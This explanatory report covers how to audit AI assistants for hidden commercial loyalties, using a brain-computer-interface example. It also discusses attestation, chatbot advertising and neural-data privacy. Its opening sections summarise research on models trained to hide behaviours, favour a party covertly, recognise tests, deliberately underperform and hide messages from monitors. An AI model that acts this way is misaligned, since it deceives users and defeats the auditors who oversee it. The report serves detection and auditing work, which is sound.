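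Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 56 models in *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers also trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which another model wrote many different texts for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

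Some of these behaviours were much easier to find than others. The agent reliably detected flattery and attempts to make users emotionally attached just by chatting with the model, because both appear in ordinary conversation. This is encouraging for anyone looking for the effects of an engagement reward. The agent rarely detected by chatting that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

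Interpretability tools helped less in *AuditBench* than they had in the earlier experiment, and on some models they made the agent perform worse. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat such a report as proof, or rely on a single method.

An audit also has to avoid flagging harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test was easier than finding a secret loyalty.

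### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances one party's interests while appearing to work normally. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how widely they activate and by how freely the model chooses what to do. At one extreme, the assistant recommends a particular shop when it receives a certain phrase. At the other, it continually judges what would help the shop and acts accordingly. A tester would have more chances to see the second kind, but each act could look like an ordinary recommendation.

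In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built test models loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme action that would help him, but were meant to do so only if the users already seemed to hold extreme views. They did so about 70% of the time in those situations, and no more than 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without that trigger.

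The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques that used only the models' text, such as direct questioning and starting a reply for the model to finish. None succeeded, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead of the trigger, direct questioning worked in 10 to 17% of attempts on the main models. Swapping in other politicians' names also helped. In an audit of one model where the auditor knew both the name and the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 18% of attempts with the right politician and 4 to 8% with each of four others.

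This is useful for Ana's builder because only a limited number of companies would benefit from steering her. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that having a specific beneficiary makes the problem more tractable. The builder could list the maker, its investors, the headband manufacturer and the main sellers, then run a paired test for each. Testing thirty candidates, with two arms of 1,560 trials each, would take 93,600 runs, which is practical for software but not for people.

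Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. When Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of the data for concerning content, it identified planted conversations even when they were a small share of the total, though less precisely as that share fell. But those conversations encouraged violence, which is easy to recognise. A thousand conversations in which an assistant politely prefers one train operator would each look harmless, so the builder should also count how often the assistant favours each company when comparing them in the data.

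### What a clean result rules out

If the assistant shows no favouritism in 300 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of favouritism is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 40 actions a day, a 1% rate would still mean almost three disloyal actions a week.

That bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the assistant is disloyal only when Ana is in a state that occurs in one session out of 1,000. The chance that 300 randomly chosen sessions include that state is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%. If the behaviour appears in 70% of the sessions where it could, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, the chance of seeing it falls to 19%. The tester would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including the state. It is therefore better for the tester to create the state deliberately.

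### Triggers in brain signals

The audits above all used text. Ana's assistant also receives labels from the decoder, and a tester who only types messages leaves those labels blank. If the assistant has learned to suggest the expensive fare when the decoder labels her as tired, a text-only test will never show it. The assistant could learn to respond to tiredness this way without anyone planting the behavior. Wu and colleagues' models did something similar with wealth. They recommended the sponsored flight to apparently wealthy customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time, although the researchers had not asked for any difference.

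The easiest way to test for this is to write synthetic labels into the model's prompt, such as "tired, 85% confidence", and repeat the paired tests for each label. This tests only the language model, not the software that feeds it. To test the whole chain, the tester can replay recorded EEG into the headband's software and change only the sponsor between runs. Replaying recordings is essential if the model receives embeddings or raw signals, because there may be no readable label to edit. Synthetic signals can add states that are rare in the recordings, but the tester has to check that the decoder processes them as it would real signals.

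Even a loyal assistant may behave differently when Ana is tired, perhaps by showing her fewer options or suggesting that she wait until morning. The tester should therefore check whether sponsorship has a larger effect when she is tired than when she is rested. This needs more data because it compares two differences. To detect that the sponsor's advantage is five points larger when she is tired, the tester needs about 3,100 trials for each of the four combinations of sponsor and state, or roughly 12,500 in total.

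Replayed signals also don't change in response to the assistant. If it shows Ana a high price, the recording continues unchanged, so the test could miss an assistant that adjusts its offer based on her reaction. One solution is to record volunteers' reactions and have the software play a matching one after each offer. Testers still can't cover every combination of states, since ten states that are each either present or absent produce 1,024 combinations. They should start with the states a seller would pay most to know about, such as fatigue, stress and craving.

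### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Researchers have produced models that behave differently depending on the apparent situation. One of the *AuditBench* models inserted hidden messages into its output only when its task appeared to be generating training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which auditors with access only to the models' text failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

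Ana's assistant might identify a test from an inbox with only three e-mails, invented names for both train operators, or the same ten minutes of EEG repeating. A builder can check for such clues by giving another model a mixture of real and test sessions and asking it to pick out the tests. If that model does much better than chance, the assistant could probably recognise the tests too. A result no better than chance is only mildly reassuring, because the assistant may detect something the other model missed.

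Hua and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a model that behaved differently under evaluation, so that it acted as though it were in normal use. Auditors with access to a model's internal activity could also use this method to reveal behaviour that the model hides during tests, but they would have to confirm the results separately, because similar methods produced false admissions in *AuditBench*.

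A more realistic test starts from actual sessions. With Ana's permission, the software could copy a session just before a purchase, including the current brain signals, and run two versions with different sponsors. It would block payments and messages from both copies. Everything the assistant had seen would be real except the sponsor, so it would have few clues that this was a test. If 400 users each made one purchase a day, they would provide the 1,560 pairs in four days. But the assistant might be disloyal only in a state that doesn't occur in those four days.

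## Checking the running product and the company behind it

A model that passes every test can still be part of a disloyal product. Suppose the maker of Ana's assistant runs a separate ranking service, which removes the cheapest fare before the list reaches the model. The model then recommends the best fare left on the list. A tester who gives the model the full list will find nothing wrong with the model.

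### What an outsider can see

Some headbands export their raw signal, so an outsider can feed the same recording into the decoder several times with a different shop on the screen each time. If the decoder reports more interest whenever the shop is one of the maker's partners, something is wrong. Many devices don't allow this test. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open technology, bought five consumer neurotechnology devices to see what they were like to use. It says the market's current defaults include closed firmware, data that users can't take elsewhere, and functions that work only through the company's servers.

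The maker can publish the assistant's system prompt, but an outsider usually can't tell whether the published text is the one in use or whether Ana's copy has an extra line. Having the model recite its prompt provides only weak evidence, because the prompt can include an instruction to leave that line out.

Retrieval and ranking are easier to check from outside. A tester can search for the same fares independently and compare the lists. If the ranking service hides the cheapest fare in 5% of searches, 60 searches have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A fare may also be missing because the data were out of date, so the tester has to check whether the missing fares come mostly from companies that pay no commission.

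Part of the ranking may depend on a second model. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that ChatGPT's advertising system uses a custom language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns and to run auctions for sponsored placements. Testing the model that writes the answers would not show how the advertising model behaves.

Tools often leave traces. A booking tool may add a referral code to a link, and Ana's bank statement shows what she paid, so an outsider can buy the same ticket by hand and compare prices. A commission paid monthly under a private contract doesn't show up in the link or on her statement.

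Outsiders depend on advertiser sign-up pages, partner programmes and published accounts to learn about the company's income. Private companies disclose less. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) notes that they avoid constant reporting to shareholders, and reports that OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing. Even full accounts would show only how much commission a company earned, not whether the commission changed what Ana saw.

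Any of these layers can also change suddenly. Privacy International warns that a software update or a new policy can alter what data a company processes, how and where. An outsider can record which version of the app is on Ana's phone, but a change on the maker's servers may leave the phone unchanged, and detecting it requires evidence from the server.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software is running on a device or server. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files that change if even one character of the file changes. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a deployed system that uses attestation and handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

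1. Apple signs each version of the server software and publishes its hashes in a log. Apple can add entries, but outsiders would be able to detect it if one disappeared.
2. When a server starts, its hardware checks the signatures and loads only approved code. Nobody can add code while the server is running.
3. The server presents the hashes of its software, with a certificate tied to its security chip.
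4. The user's device checks the certificate and looks for the hashes in the log.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The server deletes the request after replying. It has no general-purpose logging and no remote access that would let Apple's staff see users' data.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from routing a particular user to a particular server. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the sender. These protections would matter for checking loyalty as well as for privacy. Without them, a company could log two genuine versions of its software and route auditors to the one that behaves better. The software might still identify Ana from what she writes, but the code for treating her differently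 would then have to be in the published version.

### From source code to running code

The hashes identify a binary, the machine-readable file that the server runs. A reproducible build connects that file to source code, which people can read. The maker publishes the source with the exact compiler version and settings. Independent builders compile it on their own machines and compare their hashes with the one the server presents. If the hashes match, the running program came from the published source.

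Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, for example because the compiler inserts the date, so the maker first has to remove such differences. A tampered compiler could also hide the same code in every copy, so builders have good reason to use more than one compiler.

Apple promises to publish the binary of every version of its system that is in use, but only part of the security-critical source code, so outsiders have to examine much of it without the source. Apple gives them tools for this, including a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and pays for important findings.

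Commenting on the original announcement, Willison (2024) highlighted the question of how to ensure that later code changes don't break the privacy promise. The log makes each new version visible, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software. If the same rule applied to Ana's assistant, which takes 40 actions a day, it could take 3,600 actions while running a new version before any outsider could inspect that version.

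A hash can show which file of weights the language model is using, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Outsiders usually can't reproduce the weights either, because makers rarely publish all the training data and large training runs seldom produce exactly the same weights twice. Evidence about the model's objectives still has to come from behavioural tests and audits.

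### What a matching hash proves

If the hardware and its keys are sound, a match proves which code is running, but not that the code serves the user's interests. The agent that sold Bob the wrong dishwasher would pass, even though it gives weight to commissions. An outsider could at least look for that weight in the published software.

The maker could avoid even this by keeping the weight in a settings file on another server. If the system prompt and the list of commercial partners were there too, the maker could change all three without changing the program's hash. A builder who wants attestation to support a claim of loyalty should therefore put the prompt and the ranking rules inside the attested software.

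Users also have to trust whoever makes the hardware. In the original system, Apple designed the chips, signed the software and ran the data centres, although an outside observer monitored its hardware checks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system was extended in 2026 to Google's data centres, with chips from Nvidia and Intel. For components that could leak user data, attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one should not be enough to expose the data. Apple said it would phase in all the protections during a summer preview, so an auditor's certificate should list those that were active on the day of the check.

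### Other kinds of evidence

Open weights let outsiders run the model, examine its internal activity and repeat a test years later on the same weights. But Ana's product may add a prompt or a ranking service that these tests don't cover. Open models can also be disloyal, as the flight-booking tests showed.

Running the assistant on Ana's own device, as NeuroSkill does by default, keeps her signals off the maker's servers, but it doesn't stop a biased model from favouring a seller. On-device processing may not last, either. Privacy International reports that Amazon now processes every Alexa+ request on its own servers, and thinks some tasks probably need more computing power than a personal device has.

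Ana can test a claim that processing is local by disconnecting her phone from the internet and seeing what still works. She can also measure how much it uploads once it reconnects. If her headband has four electrodes, each sampled 256 times a second at two bytes a sample, it produces about 2 kilobytes a second, or 118 megabytes in 16 hours. A daily upload of 5 megabytes would be far too small to hold the full recording, but it could hold a version with most of the detail removed.

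Traffic inspection is much worse at detecting conclusions drawn from the signals. A 100-byte label sent once a minute adds up to only 96 kilobytes over the same 16 hours. It would be hard to notice among Ana's e-mails, and encryption would hide its content. A company could therefore truthfully claim that the raw signals never leave the device while sending out a running record of when she was tired.

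An independent auditor can see commission contracts, ranking code and internal messages, which Ana can't see herself or through her router. The findings apply only to the day of the audit and depend on what the maker agreed to show. An auditor paid by the maker also has a reason to please it. A useful audit agreement would let the auditor choose the date, read the commercial contracts and publish the findings without the maker's approval.

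A contract can cover conduct that no outsider can observe. The maker could promise to take no payment for ranking, to announce changes to the prompt and to bind any future owner to the same terms. Ana would still have to discover a breach and afford a lawsuit. She should also check whether the contract lets the maker rewrite it.

The Open Knowledge Foundation's proposed Open BCI Stack would make every layer of the technology more open, through open technical standards, modular hardware, portable data and systems that outsiders can audit. It would also make openness one of the criteria for approving devices. The proposal would help most with the decoder. If Ana could connect another company's decoder to her headband, she could compare the two on the same signal and leave a maker she no longer trusted without buying new hardware. But the project is at an early stage, and open hardware would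 not help anyone inspect a hidden ranking service later in the process.

### OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs

In January 2026, OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI says its chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder of Merge "in a personal capacity". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at about $250 million and names the investment firm Bain Capital among the other reported investors. It also cites a Financial Times report that Altman would not invest his own money. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* says the size of OpenAI's share is unknown.

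OpenAI says it invested in Merge Labs because brain interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI, and it plans to work with Merge on scientific models. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, calls the investment "circular". AI News, in *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces*, reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's start-up fund has backed other companies connected to Altman and that OpenAI has commercial agreements with Helion and Oklo, two energy companies linked to him.

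Politicians have since begun to examine the wider pattern. On 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) requested a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts of interest, along with all its policies on the subject since 2015. Six state attorneys general asked the US financial regulator to examine Altman's dealings and accused him of "self-dealing", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. According to the same article, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, and Altman reportedly stayed out of recent discussions about a deal with Helion.

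These reports establish that Altman has roles on both sides of the Merge deal, which is a conflict of interest if he stands to gain from Merge's success. They do not show that OpenAI overpaid or that he pushed the deal through, and the requests from the committee and the attorneys general are not findings either. Better evidence on those two questions would be the price OpenAI paid compared with what other investors paid, and the minutes showing who approved the deal.

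Altman's own interests may conflict with OpenAI's, but Ana would have more reason to worry about a conflict between OpenAI's interests and hers. Because OpenAI owns part of Merge, it could gain if its assistant persuaded her to buy a Merge headset. Once Merge has a product to sell, a tester can add Merge to the list of companies for paired tests. Rival makers of brain interfaces could also report whether OpenAI offers them the same models and terms it offers Merge.

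### Advertising in chatbots

The day after the Merge announcement, OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). In it, OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that they will be separate and clearly labelled, and that the company will never sell users' data to advertisers. OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and will always offer an ad-free paid plan.

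OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In March, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, because users would probably not notice a slight bias.

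Critics focus on how hard the central promise is to check. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product without access to training data or fine-tuning. *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* (2026), on the anonymous website chatgptads-info.pages.dev, says OpenAI claims that it matches ads only after ChatGPT has written the answer and never shows them to the model. If so, an ad could not affect the answer above it, but OpenAI could still bias answers by training the model on which ones led to clicks.

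The ad formats have also changed since then. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports that OpenAI is testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a request. OpenAI presumably has to choose these ads before the answer is complete, so anyone who relied on the earlier description should check again.

Users of the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, so outsiders can test OpenAI's promise by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers favour advertisers. If both accounts use the same model, a difference would be evidence against the promise. Finding no difference would not rule out a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model, because that bias would affect both accounts equally.

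OpenAI has arranged some outside checks of its advertising. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes partners that measure whether ads lead to purchases, and pilot schemes to verify that ads don't appear alongside unsuitable conversations. These checks mainly serve advertisers, whereas users need someone to check the assistant's answers. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a subpoena served on OpenAI in June covers advertising, user retention and flattery by its models. State investigators may be able to do more than the outside partners, because the subpoena could produce documents that no outside test would reveal, but so far this is only an investigation.

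Anthropic, a competitor, said in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would stay free of advertising. A promise of no ads is easier to check than a promise of independent answers, because a single ad breaks it. But it gives less assurance against other sources of bias, such as commissions on bookings or the wish to keep subscribers. Companies can also change their promises. Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18.

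Neither kind of promise quite fits Ana's assistant. ChatGPT can print an ad below its answer, but an assistant that books a ticket makes one choice, with no separate space for the sponsor, so the promise has to cover its actions as well as its answers. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health. A train ticket is a harmless topic even if the headband shows that Ana is exhausted, so the rule would have to cover her state as well as the topic.

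### Claims, evidence and new checks

Each piece of evidence applies to one version of the product under one owner. Every check should be repeated if the product is sold to a new owner, who may have different commercial partners and may also acquire the users' brain recordings.

| Claim | Evidence an outsider can seek | What it could miss | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No paid ranking" | Independent searches, paired tests, an auditor's review of commission contracts | Favouritism that appears only in rare situations | A new commercial partner or source of income |
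| "Signals stay on the device" | Tests with the internet off, upload volumes, a reproducible build of the app | Small labels sent with other data | An app or firmware update, or a new cloud feature |
| "Our servers run the published software" | Attestation that the user's own device checks | Settings loaded from elsewhere, flaws in the hardware | New server hardware, a new data-centre operator or a newly discovered chip flaw |
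| "Updates do not change the objective" | Hashes of the weights, prompt and ranking rules, with the same paired tests before and after | A change in behaviour that the tests do not trigger | Every update, including changes made only on the server |
| "Ads do not influence answers" | The same questions with ads on and off, an audit of training data and rewards | Bias already present in both versions | A new ad format or a new way of selecting ads |
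| "We have no stake in what we recommend" | Ownership records, audited accounts, a contractual promise | Private agreements and undisclosed holdings | An investment, a merger, a sale or a change of leadership |

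## Limiting what is inferred from neural data and who gets it

Ana wore the headband so that her assistant could tell when it had annoyed her. A company that buys the assistant's maker would also get the recordings, and may be more interested in them than in the headband. It could search them for signs of insomnia, anxiety or neurological illness without needing to record her again.

### One recording, many inferences

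An electrode picks up whatever voltage reaches it. The recording of Ana's reaction to a wrongly moved meeting also contains the slow rhythms of drowsiness, signals from her jaw movements and features peculiar to her brain. The assistant's decoder uses only a small part of this, but anyone who keeps the recording can run a different decoder on it later.

Software can also provoke revealing neural signals, as in cognitive probing. In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues showed that an app could use a consumer EEG headset to infer information its wearer had not agreed to share. The app flashed pictures such as bank cards, faces and digits, and checked for the larger response that people tend to have to something familiar or relevant. This worked better than guessing but did not reliably reveal the answer. *NeuroPriv* (2026), a proposal for protecting wearable EEG, cites early work of this kind as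 evidence that such a headset can leak private information. The wearer must watch the screen through many repetitions for the attack to work, though an assistant could spread these over the day. An opinion piece in Scientific American notes that companies already sell "brain-fingerprinting" to police forces for questioning suspects.

Until recently, each new inference needed its own large set of labelled recordings, and the expense of collecting them gave users some protection. Brain foundation models have reduced that expense. Developers train these models to fill in hidden stretches of unlabelled recordings. The models learn general patterns this way, and developers can then adapt them to a particular task. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes BrainWave, a model trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings,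 some of them from electrodes inside the skull. BrainWave needed only five labelled examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease, and fewer than ten to distinguish children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from others. After its developers tuned it on seizures recorded at a hospital in Brno, it worked at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, on different equipment, with no further training.

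Hanley and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliable these models will be in ordinary use. But they point out that a company that sold a headband for sleep could now try out mood or focus monitoring for a fraction of the former cost. This makes it cheap to use Ana's recordings for purposes other than the one she made them for.

Employers are one likely customer for neural data. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that some already monitor truck drivers and miners for fatigue, and that an electric power company in China has reportedly sent workers home when sensors in their hats raised a warning. It adds that analysts can look for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder in brain data, and that an employer could use the results in hiring or firing.

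Such an inference can do harm even if it is inaccurate. If 5% of job applicants have depression and a test is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't, about two-thirds of those it flags are not depressed. The employer may still reject them, and they may never learn why.

### What a few electrodes cannot do

Most consumer EEG devices have one to six electrodes, while a typical clinical system has 19 to 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. With so few sensors, most of the scalp is uncovered and it is hard to tell where in the brain a signal came from. These devices can detect patterns associated with sleep or attention, but they cannot read what a person is thinking, as Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* reports.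 For comparison, the second version of Meta's BrainQwerty, an experimental non-surgical system that infers what people are typing from their brain activity, gets 61% of words right on average.

BrainWave's results do not show that Ana's headband could diagnose Alzheimer's disease, because BrainWave's developers had recordings from hospitals. Her recordings come from a few sensors that shift whenever she chews or pushes back her hair. A seller who claims to read her politics or honesty from such a signal should have to show results from the same headband, worn in ordinary life by people whose data was not used to train the model.

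These limits apply to the decoders of 2026. Hanley and colleagues think that foundation models may separate brain activity from movement better than older software does. A better model cannot recover signals the electrodes never picked up, but it may extract information from the recording that earlier software missed. If the maker keeps Ana's files for ten years, her privacy will also depend on what future decoders can infer from them.

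### What Science found in 57 companies' policies

On 4 November 2026, Science magazine published a year-long investigation, conducted with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, into what neurotechnology companies do with their customers' recordings. The investigation found that the industry had accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG.

The main case was Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, which works with NeuroSkill. Interaxon had trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of its users' recordings, more than BrainWave's developers used, but its privacy policy had not explicitly mentioned this. Adnan Jinnah, a customer who had worn a Muse for years to track his sleep, did not know that his recordings might have gone into an AI system. When Science asked about this, Interaxon's marketing chief, Nadia Kumentas, replied, "We agree users should be explicitly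 informed." She also said the company aimed to use as much eligible data as possible.

Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, was training its Large Brain Model partly on recordings from customers who use its high-end devices. Both companies changed their privacy policies after the reporters' questions. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headset, now discloses that it trains models on de-identified data, meaning data without names and similar details. According to Centrum.cz's *Měřili si spánek. Jejich mozkové vlny mezitím trénovaly umělou inteligenci*, Interaxon's new policy also lets it keep using de-identified and aggregated information after it has removed some of a user's personal data. Emotiv also discloses that it trains on user data, but it requires opt-in consent, so users can refuse.

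Science also examined the policies of 57 companies that sell devices for recording brain signals. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, summarises the counts:

| What the companies' policies covered | Companies |
|---|---|
| No privacy policy at all | 4 |
| A policy for website visitors only | 11 |
| An explicit promise not to sell brain data | 6 |
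| Permission to pass brain data to a new owner | More than two-thirds |

More than two-thirds of the 57 companies, or at least 39, allow the transfer. If these are all among the 42 companies that have a policy for their devices, a customer who avoids the 15 without one will almost certainly encounter this clause. Most policies also allowed the company to give some anonymised information to third parties, and according to Mediafax, they did not always make clear whether that included brain recordings.

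Training models on neural data can have real benefits. The start-up Piramidal trained a model on more than 4 million hours of EEG. After tuning on the Cleveland Clinic's recordings, the model detected about nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study. Some people would gladly contribute their data to such work, and others might do it for money. The Chinese company MATRIX is developing a platform that would pay users for access to their sleep data, though critics worry that people on low incomes would sell because they need the money. The possibility that people would donate or sell their data does not excuse a company that took it without asking.

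### An earlier review of 30 companies

In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) reviewed 30 consumer companies for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. According to The Digital Speaker's *Mind Your Data*, 29 of them had potentially unrestricted access to users' neural data, and only 12 let users withdraw consent and ask for deletion. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies could share the data with third parties and that two sold it.

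The two reviews do not establish a trend, because they differed in their questions and in the companies they covered. Neither covered all 153 consumer companies counted by the Centre for Future Generations. Yuste chairs the foundation, so a reader might suspect that he and his colleagues looked for the worst, but journalists who were not campaigning on the issue found much the same freedom to share data two years later.

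Both reviews relied mainly on policies, which set out what a company claims the right to do. A company with a very broad policy might never sell any data. A policy can also leave out something the company does. Someone who had read Interaxon's old policy closely would still not have learned about the training, which came out because reporters asked. A careful buyer should therefore ask the company in writing whether it has trained, or will train, any model on customers' signals.

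### Why EEG without a name is not anonymous

Interaxon removed names and e-mail addresses before training its model. A July 2025 version of Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* went further, listing EEG among "other types of non-identifiable information". That description is hard to defend because researchers have used persistent differences between people's EEG, including the strength and frequency of their rhythms, to recognise the same person in recordings from different days.

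An attacker usually needs a reference recording already linked to Ana's name, which might come from a clinic, a second headset or a security breach. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tested this kind of attack on embeddings from EEG foundation models. When the attacker had reference recordings of all the candidates, the identification score for the first guess was 0.916, where 1 is perfect. The researchers do not claim that an attacker could name someone without a reference recording. The embeddings did reveal features of the signal even for people absent from the attacker's training data, but these were properties of its frequency spectrum, not traits such as age or illness.

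The result matters for systems such as NeuroSkill, which relies on embeddings to search a user's recordings. If a builder deletes the raw signal but keeps the embeddings, they may still identify the user.

Defences tend to protect only against the attacks they were designed for. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) re-identified people across sessions in two public datasets, then altered the signal to hide their identity. The defence works on covariance, which summarises how the voltages at different electrodes rise and fall together. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who analyse the released signal in other ways can still identify many people.

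Identifying someone from a recording is also easier when there are fewer candidates. Suppose an attacker has a named recording of Ana and searches a database that contains her and 100,000 other people. The software recognises her 95% of the time and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, so it returns about 100 false matches, and each match has about a 1% chance of being Ana. But if the files include age, sex and region, and only 200 others share hers, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.2, and a match has about an 83% chance of being Ana. Emotiv's July 2025 policy did not count demographic data as personal information either.

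An attacker who never learns a user's name can still link her recordings to one another. A hundred nights of recordings from the same unknown person reveal much more about her than one night does, and a single recording with her name attached would then identify her in all of them.

### Why deletion from a trained model is hard

The maker can delete Ana's account and recordings if she asks, but that doesn't change a model it has already trained on them. It can't erase her contribution to the model the way it erases a file, because no particular set of weights holds that contribution. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of data, and later adjustments build on earlier ones.

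The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without Ana's data, which is expensive if customers leave every week. A maker could reduce this cost by dividing its users into ten groups, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' outputs. When Ana left, it would have to retrain only her group's model. But each model would learn from a tenth of the data and would probably be less accurate.

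One person can supply a large share of the training data. A customer who wore Interaxon's headband for eight hours every night for a year would have supplied 2,920 of the company's 50,000 hours, or nearly 6%. The company would then have a reason to resist retraining the model, and the model would be more likely to have memorised features of that person's signal.

Retraining also does not change copies that the maker has already shared, or other models built from the original. Nor does it prevent anyone from using the model on Ana. A model that learned the signs of depression from other people's data can be used to check her next recording for them, even if she never contributed to its training. It is therefore much better for the maker to ask people before training on their data, and to control which inferences it runs as well as whose data it uses.

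### Collecting and keeping less

Processing Ana's signals on her phone or headband keeps them away from the maker's staff, its future owners and anyone who breaks into its servers. It also uses more battery and requires smaller models, which may be less accurate. A builder can compromise by running the first layers of a neural network on the device and the rest on a server. *NeuroPriv* describes a study of this arrangement, in which running more of the network on the device raised a privacy score but also required more computing there. The score measured how much the transmitted numbers differed from the raw signal, so a high score does not prove that nobody could identify the user from those numbers.

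Passing on only the decoded command shares even less data. If Ana sends 40 commands a day, each a choice from eight options, the commands total 120 bits, or 15 bytes, compared with 118 megabytes for the full recording. A later owner could not search those 15 bytes for signs of illness, though the timing of the commands still reveals when she is awake.

Limiting the data means the assistant can no longer learn from Ana's reactions, and it may also interpret her commands less accurately. The simulated robot arm in NI-ACT, for example, completed fewer grasps when it received only a single decoded direction. This loss may justify sharing more data for a person who has no other way to act, but probably not for Ana, who also has a keyboard. The decoder should still add its confidence to each command.

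Deleting raw signals soon after decoding them protects Ana against decoders that nobody has built yet. But without recordings, the maker cannot recalibrate the decoder or investigate why it failed, and an auditor cannot replay them to check for bias towards a seller. The software could keep only the two seconds after each of Ana's 40 actions, which add up to 80 seconds, or about 0.14% of a 16-hour day. Those seconds reveal the most about what she likes, so they should stay on her device and expire after, say, 30 days unless she donates them to an audit.

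The assistant's memory needs a separate rule, because it can retain conclusions after the signals behind them are deleted. Suppose the decoder reports stress while Ana reads a message from her sister, and the assistant notes that "Ana finds her sister stressful". Deleting the EEG does not delete that note, and the assistant may include it in a prompt to a server months later. A builder can prevent this by keeping inferred states in a separate store with an expiry date and barring the assistant from copying them into its general notes. The record of reasons in Ana's specification can point to an entry in that store without repeating it.

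Separation means the assistant retains less information. It might not keep a record that Ana writes her worst e-mails after a bad night, even though she might have wanted it to. She can tell the assistant this herself, which makes it a stated goal or preference that she can withdraw.

### Encryption, federated learning and differential privacy

Encryption stops outsiders from reading data in transit or in storage. Marcello Ienca and his colleagues found in 2018 that most consumer brain-computer interfaces did not use secure channels to share data, and Ienca told Scientific American he believed this had not changed. In February 2026, an engineer examining the app for his smart sleep mask found login details in the code that every device apparently shared. They gave him access to other customers' EEG data, according to Tom's Hardware. Encryption would not have protected those customers if the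 shared login also gave access to the decrypted data.

Encryption does not protect Ana's stored recordings from a maker that holds the key. If only Ana holds it, the maker cannot read the recordings or give readable copies to a buyer. But she may lose years of data if she loses the key, and the maker's servers can no longer analyse her sleep.

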